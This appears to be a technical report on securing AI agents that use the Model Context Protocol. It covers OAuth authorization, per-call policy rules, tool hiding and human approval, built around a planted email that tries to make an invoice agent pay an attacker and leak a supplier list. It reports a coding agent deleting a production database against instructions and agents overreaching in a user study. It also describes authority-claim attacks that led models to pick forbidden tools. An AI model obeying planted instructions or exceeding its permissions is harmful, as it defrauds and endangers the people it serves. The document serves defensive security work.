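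In one review of 30 MCP vulnerabilities from the first 60 days of 2026, 13 let text in a tool's arguments run as a command on the server. A gateway may well pass such a call, since the caller is authenticated and the arguments have the right format. The developer has to fix the tool's code so that it treats arguments only as data, and an automated test can reject unsafe code before release. Another six vulnerabilities were in tools for testing and administering MCP servers. Attackers can reach these tools without going through the gateway.

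A flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server is the clearest example. An attacker supplied a web address where the server expected a resource name, and the server sent its own identity token to that address, giving the attacker the server's access. The token leaked over a connection that the server opened after the request had passed any gateway in front of it. Preventing this requires limiting where the server can connect and giving its token narrower rights.

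The article overstates its case slightly. It concludes that the gateway is not the earliest trustworthy point for any of the four layers of control, yet it recommends that the gateway detect when a tool's description changes after approval.

Tran and colleagues want to protect a company from its own agents, while the InfoQ article focuses mostly on flaws in servers and the tools around them, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. A company that runs both agents and servers has both problems, and a sidecar does little to stop a server from running its arguments as commands.

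Rostamzadeh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to 49 attacks. For each attack, they name the earliest layer where someone has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a second layer to contain the damage if prevention fails. For example, a malicious tool may behave well while a registry reviews it and change later. The registry is the first defence, but only the host application can observe the change when the tool runs. The researchers found that existing products concentrate on tools and leave gaps in host applications, network transport and the supply of new servers. They judged the products by what each could plausibly cover and did not test them.

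Their analysis also points to a practical difficulty, since the earliest point may belong to someone else. A company can't add a rule inside a mail server that it rents from a supplier, or retrain the provider's model. In those cases a gateway or a hook is the earliest point the company controls. Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server in its own operations behind its gateway, with no direct calls, which gives it one place to apply rules to servers of varying quality.

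### Placing checks for the invoice agent

The planted email contained instructions to pay €4,800 to a new account, read the supplier list, and send the list as an attachment to an outside address.

The accounting system is the best place to stop the payment because every payment passes through it, including one made with a stolen password, and it can refuse any account number that differs from the supplier's record. A person should have to approve changes to that record through a channel the agent can't use. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing, a failure that access control enforced outside the model should have prevented.

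If the accounting system can't support the rule, the finance server is the next choice, provided that no other program on the laptop has a credential for the accounting system. A gateway or sidecar could also apply the rule by looking up the supplier's record, as long as the finance server refuses direct connections. A hook could stop the payment too and, unlike the others, can show the employee that the new account number came from an outside email. The operating system and the network edge are of little use because they can't distinguish this payment from the dozens of legitimate ones the agent makes.

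Reading the supplier list is harder to forbid, since the agent needs supplier records to match invoices. The file server could instead return only the record for the supplier on the invoice, so the agent could leak only that one. If the company can't change the file server, the host application can filter the result before the model reads it. A shared gateway could filter the result only if the company moved the file server behind it.

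The hook has the best information about the outgoing message, because the host application handled both the read and the attachment. It could block anything from the supplier folder from being sent outside the company. The mail server lacks that history but can still hold attachments sent to addresses that aren't existing contacts. A gateway in front of the mail server could apply the same recipient rule, and the mail service behind the server could apply it to messages from employees and other agents as well. The network edge is a poor place for this check. If an outside provider hosts the mail, the message leaves from the provider's machines, and the company's edge handles only an encrypted request much like the ones that fetch mail.

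An agent that could run programs could also upload the list to a website. A hook might not recognise the upload inside a script, so the company would need to restrict connections at the operating system or the network edge. The invoice agent can't run programs. If its company has time for only two checks, it should choose the account-number rule in the accounting system and the recipient rule in the mail service. Both work with any host application, and neither depends on anyone noticing the planted text.

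## Establishing who is calling and what authority was passed on

The account-number rule and the recipient rule work the same way for every caller, but many other rules depend on the caller. For example, if only accounts staff may create payments, the finance server needs to identify which employee a call is for, which program sent it, and what the employee allowed that program to do.

For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth 2.1, a draft internet standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. An authorization server logs the user in, asks for consent and issues access tokens. Under the protocol's *Authorization* specification, the MCP client obtains a token on the user's behalf and the MCP server checks it.

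### How a client gets a token

Suppose the employee connects the invoice agent to the finance server for the first time, and both follow the revision of July 28, 2026.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The finance server replies with the status code 401, meaning that it requires authorization. The reply can include the address of the server's resource metadata and the necessary scopes, such as `invoices:read`.
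2. The client downloads the resource metadata, a document that lists at least one authorization server for the finance server. If the 401 reply gave no address, the client tries standard locations on the finance server.
3. The client picks an authorization server and downloads its metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and requesting tokens. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the issuer identifier in this document must be identical to the one the client used to find it. The client therefore rejects a document from an attacker's address that names an honest issuer.
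4. The client identifies itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) puts a client ID agreed in advance first. Without one, the client gives the web address of a document containing its name and the addresses where it can receive replies. The July revision deprecates an older method, in which clients registered themselves automatically.
5. The client opens the login page in the employee's browser. Its request lists the scopes it wants, and the `resource` parameter gives the finance server's address. The client also creates a secret and sends a value derived from it, a technique called PKCE.
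6. The employee logs in, sees a consent page with the client's name, and approves.
7. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, and should include its own issuer identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one it recorded earlier, and stops if they differ.
8. The client exchanges the code and its secret for an access token, naming the finance server in `resource` again. A thief who had intercepted only the code could not do this. The client may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without another login.
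9. The client sends the access token with every request. The finance server checks that the token is valid and meant for it, and otherwise replies with another 401.
10. When the agent first tries to pay an invoice, its token allows only reading. The finance server should reply with the code 403 and name the missing scope, such as `payments:create`. The client then asks for a token with both scopes and repeats the call.

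The issuer check on the returned code is new in the July revision. A client may use many authorization servers, and one of them could be malicious. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how such a server can trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. PKCE alone doesn't prevent this, because the client sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. The issuer check prevents it only if the honest server includes its identifier, which the specification recommends but does not yet require.

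A malicious MCP server can also put the address of an internal company system in its metadata, so that the client contacts that system on the attacker's behalf. Clients that run on a company's own servers should refuse private network addresses when using this metadata.

The document behind a client ID shows who controls a web domain, but not which program on the employee's laptop will receive the authorization code. Another program on the same laptop could present the real client's document and collect the code, and the consent page would still show the name the employee expects.

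It is good practice for a client to request more scopes only when it needs them, but each new request should also include all the scopes it requested before, so the agent's permissions tend to grow during the day. Once an agent has made its first payment, it can keep creating payments until the token expires, or longer if it has a refresh token. If the first 401 reply names no scopes, the client requests every scope in the resource metadata, so a developer who lists them all there gives every agent the broadest possible token.

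### Why a token works at only one server

Suppose the mail server and the finance server use the same authorization server. The mail server receives the agent's token each time the agent fetches mail. If the finance server accepted any token from that authorization server, someone who had broken into the mail server could present the agent's token to the finance server, and only the token's scopes could limit its use.

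Checking a token's audience prevents a token issued for one service from being used at another. The client uses the `resource` parameter to tell the authorization server which MCP server the token is for, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every MCP server to reject tokens meant for another service. The client must send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, in which case the MCP server needs another way to confirm that the token is intended for it.

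The finance server also has to call the accounting system. The specification forbids it from passing on the token it received from the agent, even though that would be the easiest way to make the call. The accounting system might accept the token as though the finance server had already checked it, or treat the request as the finance server's own. The accounting system would then be a confused deputy, acting on authority that the employee gave for a different purpose. A thief with a stolen token could also use the finance server as a relay, and the accounting system's log might show the wrong caller.

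Instead, the finance server gets a separate token for the accounting system. If that token allows payments for every department, the finance server can still become a confused deputy. Before using the token, it must check what this particular employee and agent may do, because audience rules don't cover those permissions.

Consent can also go to the wrong program. Some MCP servers connect to another company's service using one client ID for all their users. After an employee approves access once, that company's authorization server may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a client with the MCP server and send the employee a link. When the employee opens it, the authorization server sees the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives an authorization code for the employee's account. The Model Context Protocol documentation therefore requires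 such MCP servers to show their own consent page for each new client.

An audience restriction doesn't stop a thief who steals the finance token from using it at the finance server, because these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A short lifetime limits the damage, but the specification recommends this without requiring it.

### What authorization leaves open

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a server can skip all these steps and still conform. Servers that support authorization over HTTP "should" follow the specification, a wording that allows exceptions.

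Local servers that use standard input and output do not go through this authorization process. They should instead take credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The invoice agent's file server therefore has no consent page and no token that limits which folders it can open.

Even a correct token gives a server little information about an individual payment. The scope `payments:create` covers both a €1,200 payment to a regular supplier and a €4,800 payment to a stranger. The specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so the finance server could require a special scope for payments above €5,000, but the fraudulent payment was for less. Checking the account number requires a finer rule than a scope, one that applies to the call's arguments.

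### The NSA's criticisms after the July revision

The NSA published its information sheet two months before the July revision. The NSA's main complaint is that MCP leaves essential controls to implementers, so security depends on their discipline. The revision fixed some of the problems the NSA identified.

| Criticism in the NSA sheet | After the July revision |
|---|---|
| Servers can send clients unprompted requests | Fixed. Servers now put these requests in replies. |
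| The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity, and an attacker who hijacks a session can impersonate a client | Partly fixed. The protocol has no sessions, but servers can create identifiers with a similar weakness. |
| No protocol rules for refreshing, revoking or reusing tokens | Partly fixed. The text covers refresh tokens, but sets no maximum lifetime for access tokens and no procedure for revoking them. |
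| Authorization is optional | Unchanged |
| Clients and servers can't exchange roles and their permissions | Unchanged. Scopes are the nearest equivalent. |
| A trusted server can gain new abilities without new approval | Unchanged. Clients can subscribe to notices of a changed tool list, but nobody has to approve the change. |
| Messages carry no signature or protection against replay | Unchanged |
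| Implementers decide what to log | Mostly unchanged. The revision describes how to trace a request across systems. |

A server that has to keep track of a half-finished batch of payments can give the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. If the server accepts the identifier from anyone, a caller who guesses it can take over the batch. Servers that use authorization must verify every request, and they should store each identifier with the user identified by the token.

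The NSA also notes that MCP does not ensure that a repeated request has the same effect as a single one. This has become more pressing because, under the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client whose connection breaks during a reply can no longer resume the reply and must send the request again under a new ID. If the payment has already gone through, the supplier gets paid twice unless the finance server or the accounting system recognises the invoice number.

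Most of the July work on authorization concerned how a client keeps track of its authorization servers, a problem the NSA sheet does not discuss. In addition to the issuer check, clients must now store credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials at another. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls the release "a decisive security-hardening pass". That seems too strong, given that the project lists both the issuer check and the credential rule among its minor changes. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and says that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision already included discovery of the authorization server.

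The NSA recommends that organisations add some of the missing controls themselves. They can sign sensitive messages and include an expiry time, which would stop an attacker from capturing a payment request and resending it later. They can also scan their networks for MCP servers that respond without a login. The scan takes little effort and finds the worst mistakes, so it makes sense to start there.

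### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In a company with 200 employees and ten remote servers, the ordinary process requires up to 2,000 separate approvals, each by an employee who may not understand what the server does. The Model Context Protocol's June 18 announcement, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), declared an extension stable. The extension moves these decisions to the company's identity provider, the service that already handles logins to work software.

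1. The employee signs in to the host application through the identity provider. The host application receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who logged in.
2. The client sends the assertion to the identity provider and asks for access to the finance server. The identity provider applies the administrators' policy, such as a rule that only the accounts group may use this server. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed document that names the employee, the client and the finance server's authorization server, along with any scopes it granted.
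3. The client presents the ID-JAG to the finance server's authorization server. That server checks the signature, confirms that the ID-JAG is addressed to it and comes from the client it names, and issues an access token.
4. The client calls the finance server with the access token, as usual.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the May draft that defines the ID-JAG, includes the second exchange so that the finance server's side keeps control of its own tokens. Its authorization server can still refuse or grant fewer scopes after the identity provider has agreed. An ID-JAG for one authorization server also can't be used at another.

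The company gains one place to grant access and one record of those decisions. Employees can't connect a personal account by mistake, because they no longer choose an account. The identity provider can also require a stronger login before it issues an ID-JAG for a sensitive server.

An access token that has already been issued can keep working after a company revokes access at its identity provider. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension's reference page, states that revocation takes effect immediately across all clients, but this is true only of new requests for access. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token 24 hours. With those lifetimes, an agent belonging to an employee who left at nine in the morning could keep making payments until the next day, unless the finance server's side also cancelled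 the token. A company that adopts the extension should ask each supplier how long its tokens last.

The employee no longer sees a consent page for each server. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* explains that when a server responds to a tool call with a 401, Claude normally shows a card inviting the user to connect. With the extension, Claude obtains a token and retries the call without prompting the user. If planted text steered the agent to a server the employee had never used, the employee would not see the unexpected card, which might have raised suspicion.

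This loss is probably small, because a consent page names a program and perhaps some scopes, never a particular payment. The host application can still ask the employee to approve individual tool calls, which is a more useful check. The greater danger is that administrators enable a server for everyone because it is easier. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that users inherit access through their existing groups and roles. Companies often created those groups for other purposes. Membership of the accounts group, for example, may justify letting a person see the payment screen but not letting that person's agent pay.

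Adoption is still early. The flow works only if the identity provider, the client and the MCP server's authorization server all support it. Okta was the first supported identity provider, and the early clients were Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian and Figma were among the first companies whose servers supported it. Parecki and colleagues recommend the ID-JAG only for clients that can keep their own credentials secret. A program installed on a laptop often can't, in which case it should send the user through the ordinary consent page.

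The instructions on the reference page also have clients declare support in an `initialize` request, but the July revision removed that request. Clients on the current revision declare their capabilities in every request instead.

### Acting as the user, as itself or as a delegate

A token can represent the invoice agent in three ways, and the choice determines which rules the finance server can apply.

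In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts as the employee. The company needs no new accounts, and the finance server applies the employee's existing rights. But an employee who can approve large payments may pass that right on to the agent, unless the scopes exclude it. The server's log may also mix the agent's payments with the employee's own.

An agent can also have its own identity, because MCP allows clients to act on their own behalf. The company can then give the agent exactly the rights its job requires, and disable it without locking out any users. This suits a job that runs overnight with no user. It works badly for an agent that serves several departments, because the finance server can't identify who made the request. An intern who isn't allowed to make payments could ask the agent to make one, and the agent would become a confused deputy.

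As a delegate, the agent presents a token that records both identities, with the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. The finance server can require both to have the necessary right. If the employee may pay up to €20,000 and the agent up to €5,000, the agent can pay up to €5,000 on the employee's behalf. It can pay nothing on the intern's behalf. Delegation is the best choice for the invoice agent, and it also gives the clearest log.

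The standards for establishing who is calling are incomplete. OAuth has an `act` field to identify the actor, the party acting on someone else's behalf, but Parecki and colleagues make it optional in an ID-JAG and leave the rules for processing an actor's credentials to future work. They warn that a client could combine an employee's genuine token with an unrelated actor's token to overstate what the actor may do. They also say that the client's identity can't substitute for the actor's, which matters when several agents run in one host application.

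Until those rules exist, the company could register the invoice agent as a separate client and write rules for each combination of employee and client. Since another program on a laptop can imitate a client, these rules should use the client's identity only to restrict what the employee may do. A program that pretended to be the invoice agent would then gain no rights beyond the employee's own.

### Checking the remote server before each call

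All of these arrangements identify the caller. The company also relies on the program that receives the call, and *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this program can change while the token stays valid. The provider might restore an old version with a known flaw, or start forwarding requests to a company it never mentioned.

Their design, published in September, requires a lease as well as the access token for riskier calls. A lease is a short-lived permission, which in the strictest cases covers only one call. The host application first states the limits of the call, such as the tool, the record it may change and the permitted range of each argument. A verifier then examines signed evidence about the software that will handle the call, a technique called remote attestation. If the software is acceptable, a lease issuer creates the lease from this result, the OAuth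 permission and the call's limits. It ties the lease to a cryptographic key that the sender must prove it holds, so a copied lease is useless without the key. A gate on the provider's side checks everything just before the tool runs.

Ding and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time and repeated 190 simulated attacks. The complete design blocked all of them.

| Part removed | Attacks that succeeded, out of 190 | What they did |
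|---|---|---|
| Proof of the sender's key | 20 | Reused a stolen token or another client's lease |
| Limit on the age of the software check | 20 | Relied on an outdated check |
| Limits on onward connections | 30 | Reached undeclared proxies or internal services |
| Software check and its link to the lease | 30 | Ran the call on compromised or substituted software |
| Signed receipts for executed calls | 40 | Omitted or forged the record |

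Every version allowed all 30 legitimate requests, so the complete design did not succeed by refusing everything. When the gate accepted only software checks up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack that changed the software between the check and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of them, and with a limit of five seconds it blocked none. The exact figures depend on the simulation, but they are good evidence that a check made when the client connects is a poor guide to whether the software is unchanged when a call is made minutes later.

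A second experiment tested six kinds of attack on agent tasks such as summarising files and commenting on GitHub issues. OAuth blocked none of the attacks, with or without a software check at connection time. The complete design blocked all six, but a simpler design that limited the tools, arguments and order of calls, without examining the server's software, blocked five. The experiment therefore supports narrow permissions more strongly than attestation.

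The complete design raised the 95th-percentile response time by 25.7%, from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds. The measurement used simulated attestation and stored results, and real hardware checks would take longer. Ding and colleagues also wrote the attacks themselves and describe the results as evidence of feasibility, not of readiness for production.

The provider has to install the gate and close every route around it. A company could ask for this from a supplier that handles payments or medical records, where a substituted program would do the most harm.

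Prompt injection is outside the design's scope. The host application derives the lease from the call the model has already chosen. If the planted email had led the model to propose the €4,800 payment, and no other rule had stopped it, the lease would have named the attacker's account and the gate would have allowed the payment.

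## Writing rules for a single tool call

The planted payment of €4,800 came from the right employee's agent and went to the right server, so only a rule about the payment itself can stop it.

### The parts of a rule

A rule for a tool call can use five kinds of facts:

- the user, such as the employee's department
- the agent, such as the invoice agent or a purchasing agent
- the tool, such as `create_payment`
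- the arguments, here the amount and the account number
- the context, meaning anything else that matters, such as the purchase order or the time of day

The decision point refuses every call by default and allows one only if a rule permits it.

A role-based rule uses only the first three, for example "anyone in accounts may create payments through the invoice agent". Such rules are easy to write and review, and they are often enough for tools that only read. But this example, like the scope `payments:create`, treats a regular supplier and a stranger alike. The company could define narrower roles, such as a clerk who may pay up to €5,000, but it cannot use a role to require that the account match the order, because the right account is different for each supplier.

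An attribute-based rule can express the match because it compares facts about the user, the tool and the call, but it is only as reliable as the sources of those facts. In MCP, for example, a server can use tool annotations to label a tool as read-only or destructive. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) suggests using these labels as one input to a policy engine, but warns that a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. A company that waives approval for read-only tools should therefore do so only for servers it already trusts.

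### Two policy languages

Companies can write these rules in ordinary program code, but a dedicated language makes them easier to review. Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a caller on a resource, and can add conditions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The order of the rules makes no difference. Cedar also has no loops, so a decision always finishes and other software can analyse the rules mathematically.

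Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a decision point that many companies already use with other infrastructure. Its defaults are less safe than Cedar's. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) point out in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* that if a policy omits the line `default allow := false`, a request that matches no rule gets an undefined result instead of a refusal. Some enforcement points may then let the request through. Cedar is the safer choice for a company starting from scratch, but a company whose staff already know Rego can reasonably stay with it.

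### The payment rule

In Cedar, the invoice company's rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.department == "accounts" &&
  context.agent == "invoice-agent" &&
  context.input.account == context.order.account &&
  context.input.amount <= context.order.unpaid &&
  (context.input.amount <= 5000 || context.second_approval)
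};
```

The model chose everything in `context.input`, while the other facts come from the access token and the accounting system. `context.order.unpaid` is the amount still owed on the purchase order, so a second payment of the same invoice fails once the first has gone through.

| Payment | Rule on amount alone | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|
| €3,200, matches its order | Allow | Allow |
| €7,500, matches its order | Second approver | Second approver |
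| €4,800, planted, new account | Allow | Refuse |

Cedar returns only yes or no, so the finance server needs a way to recognise payments that lack only an approval. It can evaluate the €7,500 payment a second time with `second_approval` set to true. If the result changes to yes, the server sends the payment to the approver. If the result is still no, something else is wrong and the server refuses the payment, so an approver never sees a large payment to the wrong account.

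The rule permits a small payment only if the accounts match. If the company instead permitted all small payments and added a rule forbidding those where the accounts differ, a failed lookup might leave the "forbid" rule with nothing to compare, and the payment would go through. Shaw's experiment had a similar gap, where a missing destination made the destination rule "not applicable".

### Where the purchase order comes from

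The agent has already read the purchase order from the employee's folder, so it could send the order's details along with the payment, but the finance server must not use them. If the planted email can get the model to put the attacker's account number in the payment, it can also get the model to put that number in the order details, and the comparison would succeed.

The agent should send only an order number, which the finance server uses to fetch the order from the accounting system. Planted text can still influence which order the agent chooses, but not what the order contains, and no genuine order lists the attacker's account. The worst remaining outcome is a payment to a real supplier at the wrong time, which the company can usually recover. This works only if the agent cannot edit orders or supplier records.

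Some products can't apply the complete rule. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, checks tool calls at a gateway with Cedar rules. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, those rules can use only the call's arguments and details of the caller. AWS points out that the model can't alter a customer tier that comes from the access token, but it does supply the order quantity, so the rule has to restrict that. A purchase order is in neither source, so the rule can't check a payment against it. One AWS example permits transfers below $10,000 for callers with a payment scope, and the planted payment would pass a rule like that. A company that uses this gateway should keep the account match in the finance server or the accounting system.

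A check inside the host application can be more flexible. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents one for an agent development kit. The Strands Agents code lets developers supply their own records and a function that adds facts to the context. That function could fetch the order, provided it queries the accounting system instead of searching the conversation.

### Hiding forbidden tools from the model

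The invoice agent doesn't need a tool that changes the approval limit. The company can tell the model not to use the tool, or hide the tool from the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared the two approaches.

Uppala built a proxy that sits between agents and MCP tools. Every tool has a label for its domain, such as payments or analytics, and every agent presents a signed token that states its role. When an agent asks for the list of tools, the proxy returns only those in the domains its role permits. MCP allows a server to vary its tool list according to the caller's credentials. The proxy checks again when a call arrives, because a model can name a tool it was never shown, by guessing or because planted text mentioned it.

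Uppala calls this attribute-based control, but the only attribute it uses is the tool's domain, so in practice it is close to role-based control.

The test used 507 tool descriptions based on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 handwritten tasks designed to make an agent use a tool outside its domain. A quarter of the tasks asked for the forbidden action directly and a quarter only implied it. Others claimed special authority, or put the forbidden action after a harmless first step. In one task, an analytics agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that the CFO wanted it to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund, and it chose the refund tool.

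Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools. In the "instructions" condition, the prompt listed every permitted tool by name and prohibited all others.

| Model | No guidance | Instructions in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority were the most effective attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which selected a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the instructions. Qwen did worst on implied requests, selecting a forbidden tool in 58% of those tasks even with the instructions.

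The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because a model can't select something that isn't on the list. The findings are in the other two columns. They probably overstate the danger for some models, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time, which left them no way to decline.

A second experiment removed this restriction and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of them, the same rate as with the forbidden tools hidden. It also tended not to act in general, completing fewer than a fifth of 140 legitimate requests under any condition. Qwen called no tool for 35% of the impossible requests with only the instructions and 86% with the forbidden tools hidden. For Llama, the rates were 13% and 29%, so even with the forbidden tools hidden, it usually responded to an impossible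 request by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit.

Compared with instructions alone, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate on legitimate work from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy never blocked an authorized call.

The three models are small or inexpensive, and Uppala tried only one wording of the instructions. Stronger models would probably comply more often. Instructions would still be an unreliable control, because a company can't know the failure rate in advance and it may change with every new model.

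The proxy adds little overhead. On a single machine with a local database, it produced a tool list in a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and in 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Including the client's connection, those times were 2.8 and 6.1 milliseconds. Instructions add more overhead in one respect, since a list of 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

Uppala's design assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool registry or stolen the key that signs the tokens. It also doesn't cover an agent that passes a job to another agent with broader rights. AWS's gateway offers similar filtering. It determines which tools the Cedar rules would always block and leaves them off the list.

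Hiding tools is an easy way to remove the ones the invoice agent doesn't need. It doesn't stop the planted payment, because the agent has to see `create_payment` to do its job.

### Allow, refuse, redact or ask a person

A decision to allow sends the call on unchanged. The other outcomes need more design.

When a company refuses a tool call, it has to decide what to tell the model. MCP lets a server report the refusal as a tool execution error, which clients should show to the model so that it can try something else. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system for restricting agents' tool calls, by default sends the model a message with the reason for the refusal and a reminder of the user's task. It can also stop the agent or notify the user. An explanation helps when the agent has mistyped an order number. Stopping the agent is better when the account doesn't match the order, because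 the model may be following planted instructions and could use its next calls to look for another way to obey them.

Redaction removes part of the data and lets the rest through. For example, the company could remove other suppliers' bank details from a file before the model reads it. It suits information but not instructions to act, because a check that reduced a €7,500 payment to €5,000 would create a payment nobody had asked for.

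The last option is to ask a person, which helps when the person knows something the rule doesn't take into account. Suppose an invoice comes to €3,240 against an order for €3,200 because the supplier added a delivery charge. The payment rule blocks it, but the company might prefer to let the employee confirm small differences.

### How MCP carries a question to the user

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out how a server can ask for more information in the middle of a tool call:

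1. The client sends the call to `create_payment`.
2. The finance server replies with the result type `input_required` and a question. It can add a `requestState`, a string in which it records what it is asking about.
3. The host application shows the employee the question.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new ID, with the answer and an exact copy of the `requestState`.
5. The finance server checks everything and either makes the payment, refuses it or asks again.

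The server doesn't have to remember the first call, because the `requestState` carries what it needs. But that string has passed through the client, so the server must assume an attacker may have changed it. If the string affects authorization, the server must protect it, for example with a cryptographic code that reveals any alteration. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's main arguments. Without the digest, someone could attach the employee's approval of €3,240 to a payment of €4,800.

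These measures don't prevent a client from using the same approval twice. For payments, the finance server has to keep its own record of which approvals it has already used.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways to put the question to the employee. In form mode, the host application displays a short form, and the employee can accept, decline or cancel. The answer travels through the host application, so the finance server has to trust that a person gave it. In URL mode, the employee opens a page on the server's own website, and the host application must not be able to inspect what happens there. URL mode is the better choice for confirming a payment, but "accept" in this mode means only that the employee agreed to open the page, so a server that treated it as approval would pay before the employee had read anything.

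Neither mode suits the second approver for the €7,500 payment. Servers must tie each question to the user who made the call and verify that the same user opens the page. Otherwise, an attacker could send the link to a colleague and benefit from the colleague's login. The finance server should put the payment in the accounting system's approval queue and tell the agent that it is pending. The approver then logs in separately and sees the order as the accounting system recorded it, without the agent's summary.

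Each client declares what it can handle, and a server must not send it anything else. Some clients don't support questions. With one of those clients, the finance server has to refuse the €3,240 payment, or the employee can make it by hand.

### How well people judge the requests

AWS warns that relying on human approval as the main control can lead to approval fatigue, and NIST made the same point about users who click "allow" without reading. The Model Context Protocol project reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which limits what a program can access.

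*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied how 113 people without software backgrounds decide what an agent may do. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

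The third group had the weakest protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They usually said yes when asked, and had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for this result, because the third group answered fewer questions than the first, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, and still didn't make better decisions. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't establish the cause. The agent also overreached without any planted text. The result is still a strong reason not to treat a person's click as a reliable barrier, even when that person isn't tired.

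A company should therefore limit questions to the few cases where the person being asked has information that the software lacks. The employee can judge a delivery charge, but few employees could tell from a prompt that an account number is wrong.

### Who writes the rules

The finance department knows how the company pays its suppliers but probably can't write rules in Cedar. A language model can translate ordinary sentences into those rules. The main danger is a rule that looks correct but allows more than it should.

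Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a model translate 372 access rules from English into Rego. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results compiled, met style checks and passed tests of what they should allow and refuse. Of the rules meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong. Some refused by default but never explicitly prohibited the action, so another rule could still permit it. The model also dropped conditions and turned "the assigned nurse" into anyone with the role of nurse, which reduces an attribute-based rule to a role-based one.

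Splitting the work into stages raised the success rate to 50.3%. The staged system extracts the parts of each sentence, checks them against a list of valid terms, and then writes and tests the rule. It got 87.5% of the prohibitions right. These figures measure whether rules pass the tests, which is an easier standard to meet than matching what the author meant.

AWS also uses a model to draft Cedar rules, then uses mathematical analysis to find mistakes such as a rule that permits everything or contains an impossible condition. The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In AWS's example, someone adds a condition to an exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. The edit looks stricter, but the exception now blocks fewer discounts. This check is well worth running on every change, but it can't detect a missing business rule, such as a limit on which accounts can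 be paid. A rule that permits payments of up to €5,000 to any account would pass because it contains no logical error.

In Progent, Shi and colleagues have a model write new rules for each task. When the user gives an instruction, the model lists the tools the task needs and the values their arguments may take, and Progent blocks every other call. The model writes these first rules before it reads any outside data, so text planted there can't influence them.

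Many tasks need more permissions as they proceed. For example, an email may include a request to post a summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules after a tool call. A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If not, Progent applies the change automatically. If so, someone or something must approve it first. This means planted text can't widen the agent's permissions without approval once the task has begun.

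On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent less useful. On a second test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. With the initial rules and no updates, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from deciding permissions before the agent read anything. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

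The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so such rules help less, though they are still worthwhile, when the model resists more attacks on its own.

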